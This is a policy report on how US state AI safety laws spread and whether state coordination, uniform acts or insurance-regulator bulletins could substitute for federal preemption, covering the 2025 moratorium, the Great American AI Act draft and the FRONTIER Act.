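# How AI safety laws spread between US states, and whether state coordination can replace federal preemption

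## State AI safety laws and the dispute over federal preemption

State legislatures have written most of the US law that deals specifically with artificial intelligence, and Congress has passed no general AI statute. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of selected bills, showed only one enacted measure in August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove them. States passed roughly 150 AI laws in 2025 alone. President Trump wants Congress to replace much of that state law with a single national standard. Members of both parties have resisted, and his plan now competes with other ways to make the rules consistent.

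Only part of this state law concerns safety. An AI safety provision legally requires a company to prevent or disclose harm from an AI system. Some provisions apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Each law identifies these companies by computing power and often by revenue. A frontier developer may have to publish a safety framework, a document on how it assesses and reduces the severe risks of its models. It may also have to report critical safety incidents to a regulator, undergo an outside audit, and refrain from punishing employees who report wrongdoing (whistleblower protection). California and New York enacted requirements for frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports in 2025, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). Illinois legislators passed a similar bill in 2026 that would also require yearly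 third-party audits. Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protection.

Chatbot safeguards apply to a wider set of companies. Operators of companion chatbots, programs that hold personal conversations with their users, must warn people that they are not talking to a human and must address risks such as self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Duties for high-risk systems are broader still. They cover AI that makes or influences decisions about someone's job, loan or housing, and mainly aim to prevent discrimination. Colorado enacted such a law in 2024 and cut it back sharply in 2026.

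### How many bills, and who is counting

The number of state AI bills varies considerably by tracker. MultiState, a firm that follows legislation for clients, counts the most broadly. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* page includes bills on study committees, education budgets, self-driving cars and facial recognition. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the legislatures' own association, keeps another tracker, and Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) gives NCSL's totals. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* gives NCSL's narrower count of bills on the private sector. Brennen's team at New York University counts enacted laws and lists data-center laws separately.

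| Tracker | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | Anything AI-related | 1,208 bills, 145 laws | 1,561 bills by March, per a Longterm Wiki summary |
| NCSL, via Free State Foundation | AI bills | Over 1,000 bills | Over 800 bills by March 20 |
| NCSL, via IAPP | Private-sector AI bills | 589 bills | No full-year figure |
| New York University, via Brennen | AI laws, without data-center laws | 159 laws | 109 laws by July 1 |

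Two trackers' counts for the same legislatures in the same month thus differ by a factor of nearly two. MultiState's count of bills rose from fewer than 200 in 2023 to 635 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. Brennen counted 109 new laws by July 1, 2026, slightly fewer than the 121 by the same date in 2025. On average, fewer than 15 percent of the bills that state lawmakers introduce become law, and for AI bills in 2025 the share was 12 percent.

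These totals are a poor guide to the burden on any one company. Of the 109 laws that Brennen counted by July 2026, 14 regulated chatbots, the most active category. Far fewer dealt with frontier safety. In mid-2026, a frontier developer faced the California and New York statutes, one whistleblower provision in Connecticut, and an Illinois bill awaiting the governor's decision. That is far from fifty conflicting regimes, though legislators in other states had introduced similar bills.

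### From state bill to state law, and what Washington can do to it

A state bill follows much the same path as a federal one. A legislator introduces it, often using text written elsewhere, and a committee holds hearings on it and amends it. Both chambers must then pass the same text (Nebraska has only one chamber), and the governor signs or vetoes it. Legislatures can override a veto, usually by a supermajority vote, but seldom do.

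Legislative calendars affect how quickly states can copy each other's laws. Most states work in two-year sessions that start in odd-numbered years. By MultiState's count, 23 of the 44 states that entered the second year of a session in 2026 let unfinished bills carry over from 2025. In the other 21, sponsors had to reintroduce their bills. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so without a special session they could not copy another state's 2026 law until 2027.

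The same calendar makes it harder to compare years. Brennen found that 29 states had enacted AI laws by July 1, 2026, down from 39 by the same date a year earlier, and suggested that federal pressure may have deterred some states. That may be so, but four states normally don't meet in even-numbered years, which could account for up to four of the drop of ten. The drop also did not follow party lines, since 61 percent of the states where Republicans held the governorship and both chambers had enacted an AI law, compared with 69 percent of those where Democrats did.

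Congress has the most power over existing state laws. It can pass a statute that displaces a state law and attach conditions to federal money that the state wants, but it cannot order a state legislature to enact anything.

A president cannot repeal a state law, but can sign or veto what Congress passes, direct the Justice Department to sue a state, and direct agencies to use powers that Congress has already given them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported. This is right about presidents but too strong as a general rule about agencies, because a regulation that an agency issues within its authority from Congress can displace state law just as a statute can. The open question is whether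 any existing statute gives an agency that authority over AI.

A court can strike down a state law if federal law displaces it or if it violates the Constitution directly, but the ruling covers only the challenged law and does not replace it. Challengers of AI laws tend to invoke the First Amendment's protection of speech and the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden interstate commerce even where Congress has not acted.

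### Express preemption, implied preemption and a federal minimum

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which ranks valid federal law above state law.

In express preemption, Congress writes the displacement into the statute. In implied preemption, a court infers it. Congress's intent is the "ultimate touchstone" in either case, according to Duke University's *Understanding Federal Preemption* (2022), a one-page guide, and judges look for that intent in a statute's text, structure and purpose. The Congressional Research Service, in *Federal Preemption* (2019), a primer by Congress's own research staff, divides implied preemption into two branches:

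- Field preemption arises where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to add rules of their own.
- Conflict preemption arises where a company cannot obey both laws at once (impossibility), or where the state law stands in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve (obstacle).

Two hypothetical cases illustrate the difference between impossibility and obstacle preemption. Suppose a federal statute required developers to keep incident reports secret and a state required them to publish those reports. Complying with both would be impossible. Suppose instead that Congress had deliberately made audits voluntary, to spare small developers the cost, and a state made them compulsory. A developer could obey both laws by having the audit, but a court might still find the state law an obstacle to Congress's purpose.

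Obstacle preemption is the kind that is hard to limit. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the federal car-safety statute had both an express preemption clause and a clause that preserved ordinary lawsuits, but the Supreme Court still found implied preemption. It barred a suit over a missing airbag because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. Anyone drafting a federal AI law meant to leave states some room therefore has to consider more than the wording of its preemption clause.

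Under a federal minimum, which lawyers call floor preemption, federal law displaces only weaker state rules. If Congress required an audit every two years, a state could require one every year but could not allow companies to wait five years between audits. A federal ceiling stops states from requiring more than federal law does. A federal rule that is both floor and ceiling leaves one rule for the whole country, which is usually what people mean when they call for a "national standard."

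### Four things a preemptive law can do

Why would anyone want preemption? The Carnegie Endowment (2025) went back over a century of federal decisions about new technologies, from nuclear power to genetically modified food, and found three main goals. Congress wanted to keep conflicting state laws from fragmenting a national industry, to restrain outlier states from imposing their preferences on everyone else, and to draw on federal expertise, especially in national security. The goal of expertise concerns who is competent to write the rule. The other two concern uniformity, and for these a preemptive federal law can do four separate things:

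1. It can remove state rules that conflict.
2. It can set one rule for the whole country.
3. It can stop states from departing from that rule later.
4. It can bind states that would not have joined of their own accord.

Federal preemption can remove existing state rules, prevent new ones, set a common rule, and bind states that object, but a given law may not do all four. A bare ban on state AI laws does everything except set a rule. A federal minimum sets a rule and binds reluctant states to it, but lets any state adopt stricter ones. Without Congress, legislatures can repeal their own conflicting rules and copy one another's text. It is harder to hold a state to its choice years later, after an election or a scandal, and no state can legislate for a neighbor that refuses to take part. Whether state coordination can replace preemption depends largely on these last two problems.

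### Federal attempts, 2025 to 2026

In the 2025 attempt, House Republicans put a bare ban on state AI laws into that year's budget reconciliation bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Reconciliation bills can pass the Senate by simple majority, while most other legislation in practice needs sixty votes, but their provisions must affect federal spending or revenue. For ten years, no state would have been allowed to "enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" or systems. Hung (2026) stresses that this would have barred state laws entirely, including those that did not conflict with federal law.

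Senators then tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays states to extend internet service. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, argued that the revision put the program's full $42.5 billion at risk, as well as the $500 million the bill added. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, co-sponsored a five-year compromise and then turned against it. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium, adopting an amendment by Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat. President Trump signed the bill without the moratorium on July 4 (Inside Privacy, *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*).

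Senators agreed less than the 99-1 vote suggests. Blackburn said she objected to blocking state laws before Congress had passed its own preemptive protections for children and privacy. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell welcomed the chance to work on a new federal framework. Neither senator had rejected federal preemption itself.

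Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were again seeking support for preemption language by November 2025. That month Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard." Jung (2026) quotes this line in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* and argues that preemption will require a deal between the parties.

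On December 11, 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It gave the Attorney General thirty days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department ninety days to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States on that list were to lose some of their remaining BEAD broadband funding, as far as federal law allowed. Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. He told his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would spare state laws on child safety, data-center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. The order's legal force is contested.

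The order's early effects are hard to see. As of mid-June 2026, the White House had not indicated that it had sued a state over an AI law or withheld money, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. States legislated heavily on chatbots and data centers, two of the areas Trump had promised to spare. Brennen thinks the promise may have softened the order's chilling effect, but notes that both subjects would probably have drawn attention anyway.

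The White House sent Congress its four-page AI framework on March 20, 2026. It urged Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens" (quoted in Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*). States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child protection, and would still control where data centers go. But the framework also said states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (quoted in PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*), a restriction that would cover the frontier safety laws.

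In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, which combined federal duties on frontier developers with a preemption clause that would expire after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It covers only the most advanced models and would create a "uniform national standard" on catastrophic risk, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. The sponsors had narrowed its preemption to the catastrophic-risk issues that the bill addresses, according to a later release on Capitol Releases. Trahan published a summary of a further revision on November 19.

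Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take over in January 2027, with plans for many new AI bills (AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, 2026). Trump can still veto those bills (Londono, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026), and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. A federal law before 2029 therefore probably needs terms that both a Democratic Congress and Trump can accept, and they disagree widely on how much state law to displace.

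### Four views on how to get consistent rules

Some advocates want Congress to set a single AI safety standard that displaces state law on the same subject. Others would rely on matching state laws, expecting that a few large states can set a standard the whole market follows. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* reports that OpenAI called this pattern reverse federalism when it endorsed the Illinois bill. A third camp favors a federal minimum that every state must meet and any state may exceed. The fourth proposal is a binding interstate compact, which each member state's legislature enacts in the same words and which binds the members as both a contract and a statute.

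## The case for one federal rule that displaces state law

Like the White House, several free-market think tanks and legal scholars want a single federal rule. They argue that a developer builds a model once and sells it everywhere, so a large state that regulates how developers build models ends up setting the rule for all the others. They also argue that following many sets of rules costs money, which small firms can least afford, and that the worst dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, threaten the whole country, so the federal government should handle them.

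### One model for fifty states

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told a House Judiciary subcommittee that whatever one state requires of AI training ends up in the model that everyone uses (*Kevin Frazier Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, 2025). A training run can last months, he argued, and no lab can afford fifty of them, one for each state. He contrasted AI labs with pig farmers. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from animals raised in too little space, but farmers elsewhere could raise some pigs for California and the rest as before.

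This argument is strong against a law that dictates how a developer trains a model, but weak against the frontier safety laws, which mainly require documents and reports. A developer can publish the same safety framework in California and New York without retraining its model.

Differing definitions are a better example of the burden a patchwork creates. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, warned the same subcommittee about dozens of meanings for terms such as "high risk" AI or a "consequential decision." A company that sells hiring software in thirty states would have to check its product against each definition, even if every state had the same goal. Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, also quoted a 2025 paper by Kristian Stout for the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group. Stout argued that fragmented state rules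 make it harder to share data, find users and make systems work together.

Thierer also complained about California, which had almost 50 AI bills pending in September 2025, and New York, which had more than 130. If companies everywhere follow the strictest state, no other state can try a lighter approach, and the usual defense of states as laboratories for policy fails. Thierer and Frazier repeated the point in a 2026 R Street Institute article, noting that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had boasted that the state's frontier law set the "national standard."

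These two complaints conflict. If every company follows California's rule, the patchwork disappears, and the remaining objection is about who wrote the rule. Frazier objects that people in other states would be governed by legislators they never elected and cannot remove. That is a fair point about democracy, but it gives a company no reason to prefer Congress unless Congress would write a rule that costs less to comply with.

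### What compliance costs

Neither man's testimony nor their joint article gives a measured cost of complying with state AI laws. For figures, Thierer cites two 2025 essays by the policy analyst Will Rinehart, one of them titled *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* These figures are projections, not records of what companies have spent, and Thierer opposes the legislation. Frazier's footnotes include a 2022 working paper by Janßen and colleagues on apps lost after the GDPR, Europe's data protection regulation. But the GDPR is a single regulation for the whole European Union, so its effects are evidence of how much strict rules cost, and provide little evidence of the extra cost of having many different sets of rules.

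Thierer's case rests mostly on the number of state bills, though most bills never become law. MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) found that only 26 of the AI laws states had enacted that year imposed broad mandates on the private sector.

Small firms have fewer lawyers to handle the same paperwork. California's AB 2013 is a good example, because it requires developers to post summaries of their training data and has no size threshold, so a startup has the same duty as OpenAI. The burden on startups is a weak argument against frontier safety laws such as New York's, since their thresholds exclude most startups.

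### National security and federal capacity

Frazier argues that the regulation of frontier models belongs "squarely and exclusively" to the national government because AI has made biological weapons easier to build. Thierer adds that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence that federal officials have.

Bullock (2026), who opposes broad preemption, offers the best evidence for a federal role. *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary on the Institute for Law & AI's website, compares what state and federal regulators could do with similar laws. Illinois would require auditors to have "demonstrated competence," but its law gives no agency explicit power to define that. The AI company also chooses and pays its auditor, so auditors would compete to be the most lenient. xAI complies with California's frontier AI law by publishing a bare-bones framework, and the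 state has no realistic way to demand a better one. A federal agency with the power to write detailed rules could set minimum standards for both audits and frameworks.

Bullock also points to June 12, 2026, when the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, the company had to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock objects that officials improvised with powers Congress had designed for something else. That is a strong reason for a federal statute, but it does not show that state disclosure laws stand in the way of one.

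One argument for a federal rule is that challenging state laws in court, one at a time, may not be enough. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law, and the state soon agreed to pause enforcement. But the department relied on a private company to bring that case, and Jung, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, expects the department to have a harder time when it sues on its own.

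### What the Great American AI Act draft would do to the states

The June 2026 discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan turned these arguments into a legislative proposal. Its key provision for states, Section 121, would displace state and local rules "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model, as quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Development means what a developer does to a model before deployment, including setting training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy.

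States would keep their power over what happens once a model is deployed. They would also keep general laws on matters such as civil rights, labor, copyright and consumer privacy, along with common-law claims such as product liability. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists five state measures that the draft would displace in whole or in part:

| State measure | What the state requires | What the draft would put in its place |
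|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Safety frameworks and incident reports, plus audits in Illinois | Similar federal duties, plus audits by federally licensed organizations |
| California AB 2013 | Summaries of training data from developers of every size | Disclosure by frontier developers only |
| California SB 942 (in part) | Watermarks on AI-made images, audio and video, from companies with over 1 million monthly users | Voluntary federal standards |

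Sections 111 and 112 contain the replacement rules. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report with each new frontier model. It would also have to report critical safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would also have to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by CAISI, to check their compliance and judge whether the framework is good enough. Fines could reach $1 million a day, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*. State attorneys general could request the reports and sue to enforce the federal rules.

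The draft would thus take rulemaking away from states but leave them a share of enforcement. It would also authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, which now gets $15 million. Sections 111 and 112 and the ban on state rules would all expire after three years. If Congress then did nothing, states could again make their own rules.

Trahan's office named five state laws that Section 121 would remove, but the number depends on how courts read "specifically regulating," a phrase Bullock did not find in any existing preemption statute. The phrase is narrower than "relating to," which can cover any law with a connection to the subject, and probably broader than "expressly regulates," which covers only laws that name the subject in their text. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. In that case, federal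 law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and California instead banned the sale of certain meat. The Court struck down the sales ban because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses.

By that test, the draft would also displace parts of a Texas AI law that prohibits developing systems to produce child sexual abuse material, as well as Colorado's slimmed-down 2026 law. It might displace chatbot laws such as Idaho's if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes the same objection more broadly in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026). It argues that the line between development and deployment fails because developers do all the core safety work, including fixing a biased or dangerous model.

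The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. According to Jung, Anthropic wanted courts to read any preemption narrowly and to resolve doubts in favor of the states. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as skeptical of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies.

### The FRONTIER Act and other federal bills

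The FRONTIER Act, the draft's successor, would restrict states less. The House sent it to two committees on the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced it (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Section 9 of the introduced text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) drops the category of "development" and would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, third-party audits of how developers manage that risk, and reporting of safety incidents.

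States would keep general laws, rules on how deployers and users use AI, and rules on their own agencies' use of AI. They would also keep laws that protect minors from harmful AI systems, which the June draft had left in doubt. The proviso that protects developers from state duties on training applies to the clause on deployers and users but not to the clause on minors, so a child-safety law that forced changes in training would have a good chance of surviving preemption.

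The narrower ban has no expiry date, and its use of the word "new" is ambiguous. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) confirms that the sponsors aimed Section 9 at the California, New York and Illinois measures. All three came before the bill, so a court would have to decide whether "new" means later than the federal act or additional to its requirements. If it means later, all three could survive.

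The federal duties would come in tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on it and report incidents. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need frameworks and annual compliance audits. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would undergo continuing assessment by a licensed organization. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. This power goes well beyond anything in the June draft, and it is the kind that the national security argument supports.

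Other members of Congress have proposed different kinds of preemption. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, from March 2026, would displace state laws that conflict with its provisions. The Future of AI Innovation Act, from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, would write CAISI into law and have it help agencies develop voluntary best practices. Jung thinks this would let agencies occupy the whole field, displacing state law by implication. That seems doubtful because voluntary practices are a weak basis for field preemption.

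### Removing state rules and putting nothing in their place

Critics of preemption reply that its supporters have tried to clear away state law without writing a federal rule. They are right about the 2025 moratorium. Bullock, who wants a federal law, says it would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing." The criticism also applies to Representative Michael Baumgartner's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). That September 2025 bill would have paired a temporary moratorium with a federal action plan, and a plan does not bind developers. Senator Ted Cruz went further the same month. He had pledged to bring the moratorium back, and he also proposed the SANDBOX Act, which would let the government suspend federal rules that AI companies identified as obstacles, according to the Center for American Progress.

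The same reply applies to Thierer's testimony. He asked Congress to displace state rules on frontier models, but said only that Congress "could" add new federal duties, such as transparency requirements. By 2026 Thierer and Frazier were suggesting that Congress federalize the California and New York standards through CAISI. A period without either state or federal rules matters less to Frazier, because he reads the Constitution as not permitting states to step in when the federal government fails to act on a national problem. Someone who thinks frontier models are already dangerous has little reason to accept that reading, since it would leave the danger unregulated for as long as Congress stayed deadlocked.

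The reply mostly does not apply to Blackburn's draft, because state laws that do not conflict with a federal act would stand. It applies to only parts of the Great American AI Act. That act would hold frontier developers to federal duties at least as demanding as the state ones, but it would replace California's watermark rule with voluntary standards and no longer require smaller developers to summarize their training data. Trahan's office defends the training data change as relief for startups and open-source developers.

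It does not apply to the FRONTIER Act on any of the three subjects the act covers, at least for the largest companies. But the act leaves a gap for smaller models, because its ban on state rules protects AI developers of every size, while the federal duties begin at 10²⁶ operations. The new Under Secretary for AI Security could raise that threshold by regulation. If a developer found a way to train a dangerous model with less computing power, neither the states nor the federal government could require it to disclose or audit the risk under a law written for AI.

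Bullock also worries that any broad federal rule, even a good one, would block whatever laws states would have passed in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as models became more capable. State legislators wrote the current frontier laws as a foundation for stronger ones, and states have so far found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. The June draft would have let states resume legislating after three years, while the FRONTIER Act would make them wait until Congress changed the law.

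## The case for uniformity through matching state laws

If Congress stays deadlocked, states could still arrive at one standard by enacting the same duties one after another. OpenAI has become the best-known advocate of this approach. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (July 15, 2026) that states can build "a de facto national standard" by passing laws that mirror one another. He asked them to copy three elements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious safety incidents, and independent audits. He presented California, New York and Illinois as already aligned on these, although only Illinois requires the audits.

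Lehane treated most other provisions as things legislators add to win votes, and warned that they lead to "policy creep." His short list for the states leaves out whistleblower protection, which all three frontier laws contain. He lists it instead among the duties he wants Congress to impose.

He also wanted the federal government to keep much of the work. CAISI would test the most capable models because of its expertise and access to classified information, the same reasons Thierer gave. States would not make national security decisions or carry out highly technical reviews, but could keep experimenting with youth protection, energy policy and AI education. Lehane still called a federal framework "essential." OpenAI therefore treats matching state laws as a temporary measure and an early version of the federal law it would prefer.

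OpenAI also has a commercial interest in which text the states copy. In March 2025 it urged the federal government to preempt state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). After that effort stalled, the company began lobbying state by state, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy*, which draws on Politico's reporting. In April 2026 an OpenAI representative testified for Illinois bill SB 3444, which would shield developers from some liability for mass-casualty disasters. She warned of "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements," according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was markedly weak and unlikely to pass.

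OpenAI later endorsed a much stricter Illinois bill, SB 315, which became the state's frontier AI law. In an article for the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, the company wrote that it had engaged with policymakers as the bill took shape. OpenAI used the argument for consistency to support both a liability shield and an audit mandate. The same argument can support almost any rule, provided every state adopts it, so it can't be used to judge whether the rule protects anyone.

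### Why a few large states may be enough

Matching laws can work without all fifty states. Frazier's point about AI training applies to any product that is expensive to sell in different versions. The company follows the strictest rule among the markets too large to abandon, and it follows that rule everywhere, a pattern known as the California effect. *Technology Federalism* (Kohler, 2025) applies the term to California's record of setting national standards in fields from the environment to consumer protection. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called the European Union's similar influence abroad the "Brussels effect." It works partly because other governments copy EU rules and partly because companies choose to apply them elsewhere.

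One state's rule does not become the national standard when a company can cheaply separate its markets. For years carmakers built one version of a car for California and another for the rest of the country, because putting California's stricter emissions equipment on every car would have cost more. Chatbot rules have the same weakness, since an operator that knows roughly where its users are can show a warning only to Californians.

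Some frontier safety duties are much harder to confine to one state. Once a developer publishes a safety framework, people in Ohio can read it as easily as people in California. An auditor who checks a developer's safety practices for Illinois is also checking the practices that protect everyone else. But incident reports go to the regulators each law names, so Ohio's officials may never see them.

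The strict state also has to enforce its rule. If California cannot make xAI replace a bare-bones framework with a serious one, the bare-bones version spreads to the other states.

The rules must also be compatible, though they need not be identical. Illinois added audits to duties that developers already had in California and New York, so a company that meets the Illinois standard has little left to do elsewhere. But if one state required developers to publish something that another state banned them from publishing, they could not satisfy both by following the strictest rule.

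MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three frontier laws as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* goes further, concluding that the three states "have effectively created a national compliance standard." This fairly describes what the largest developers now have to do, but attorneys general in the other forty-seven states cannot sue under California's law, and those states would have no say if California repealed it. A state therefore has a reason to pass its own copy even if every developer already complies.

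The same mechanism undercuts Lehane's plea for discipline. If companies follow the strictest large state, any large state that copies the common text and adds one provision raises the standard for the whole country. That may appeal to people who want stronger safety rules, but it won't appeal to companies that want a fixed and predictable rule.

### Uniform acts

The Uniform Law Commission, a nonprofit founded in 1892, drafts matching laws for every state to enact. Its more than 300 members are all lawyers, judges or law professors appointed by the states and three other US jurisdictions.

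A Uniform Law Commission study committee first considers whether a subject needs an act. If the commission goes ahead, it appoints a drafting committee of commissioners and a reporter, who is usually a law professor. An adviser from the American Bar Association and observers from interested groups join the committee's meetings, which usually take place three times a year for at least two years, according to the commission's *Drafting Committees*. The full commission then debates the draft line by line at its annual meeting, where at least twenty states must vote for it, according to the commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026). Commissioners then try to persuade their own legislatures to adopt the act, but legislatures can amend or ignore it.

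Some uniform acts have spread to every state. All fifty states have adopted at least part of the Uniform Commercial Code, which dates from 1952 and governs sales and other business transactions. All fifty have also adopted a 1983 act that lets adults manage property on behalf of children, according to Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026). At least 46 states have adopted a more recent act on access to a person's digital assets, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Uniform Law Commission Finalizes Model State Privacy Law*.

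The Uniform Law Commission's 2021 privacy act failed in the states, although the commissioners had approved it 52–1, with only Maine opposed (Troutman Pepper, *A Step Toward a Uniform State Privacy Law*, 2021). More than a year after the vote, legislators had introduced it only in Nebraska, Oklahoma and the District of Columbia, and none of the three had enacted it (Georgetown Law Technology Review, *The ULC's Mismatched Priorities Resulted in a Privacy Act*). States mostly copied the existing Virginia or California laws instead, according to an article on JD Supra.

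This is partly because the commission's act had an unfamiliar design and came after California, Virginia and Colorado had already passed privacy laws. Privacy advocates opposed the act, which gave people no right to make a company delete their data. Commercial law is easier to standardize because buyers and sellers both gain from knowing which rule applies, and they often care less about what the rule is. AI safety looks more like privacy, because advocates and companies disagree about how much protection the law should give, and three state laws are already available to copy.

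The Uniform Law Commission has barely started on AI. In September 2023 it formed a committee to study state governments' own use of AI, including procurement, audits and bias, according to CDIA, a trade association for consumer data companies. In April 2026 the commission still listed it as a study committee, along with one on children's online safety. A drafting project on pornographic deepfakes was inactive. None of the four acts that the commission approved in July 2026 concerned AI, and no committee was drafting an act on frontier developers. Even if the commission skipped the study stage and appointed drafters in early 2027, two years of work would put the final vote at its July 2029 meeting, and most legislatures could not act before 2030.

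### The insurance commissioners' bulletin

Insurance regulators have moved much faster, mainly because they didn't have to wait for legislatures. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the states' chief insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023. Drafters from 15 states had put three successive versions out for comment, according to Carlton Fields' *In the Big Top Spotlight*. A commissioner who issues the bulletin tells insurers how existing insurance law applies to AI and that they should have a written program for governing it, but the bulletin is not itself a law or regulation.

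NAIC (2026) lists 24 states and the District of Columbia as having adopted the bulletin by May 1, 2026. Twenty of those states, plus the District, had done so by the end of 2024, thirteen months after the NAIC approved it. The law firm Quarles' *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin* (2025) found that adopting states had made little or no material change to the text. No AI statute has spread between state legislatures as quickly and with as few changes.

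After March 2025, however, only Hawaii adopted the bulletin. California, New York, Texas and Colorado have their own insurance rules or guidance, and Florida is listed neither as an adopter nor as having its own. So none of the four most populous states has adopted the bulletin, which matters because the California effect depends on large markets. The bulletin also "carries no authority," according to *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (Hilton, 2026). In May 2025, the commissioners asked for comments on whether to write a model law on AI, which legislatures would have to pass. They were still discussing next steps late that year, according to NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group Meeting Summary Report* (2025).

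In the meantime, the commissioners have tried to standardize how states examine insurers. In March 2026, twelve states began jointly testing a common set of questions about insurers' AI. They hold monthly calls to avoid sending insurers duplicate requests, according to Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*. The plan was to adopt the finished questions at the NAIC's November meeting.

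Legislatures have passed differing versions of an older NAIC model law on data security. The law requires insurers to notify regulators of cyberattacks, and the details of that requirement vary across the 28 jurisdictions that adopted it. Regulators now propose a shared online portal with a single form that covers every jurisdiction's variations, according to NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026). In August, the project was awaiting a security review because the NAIC had recently suffered a cybersecurity incident.

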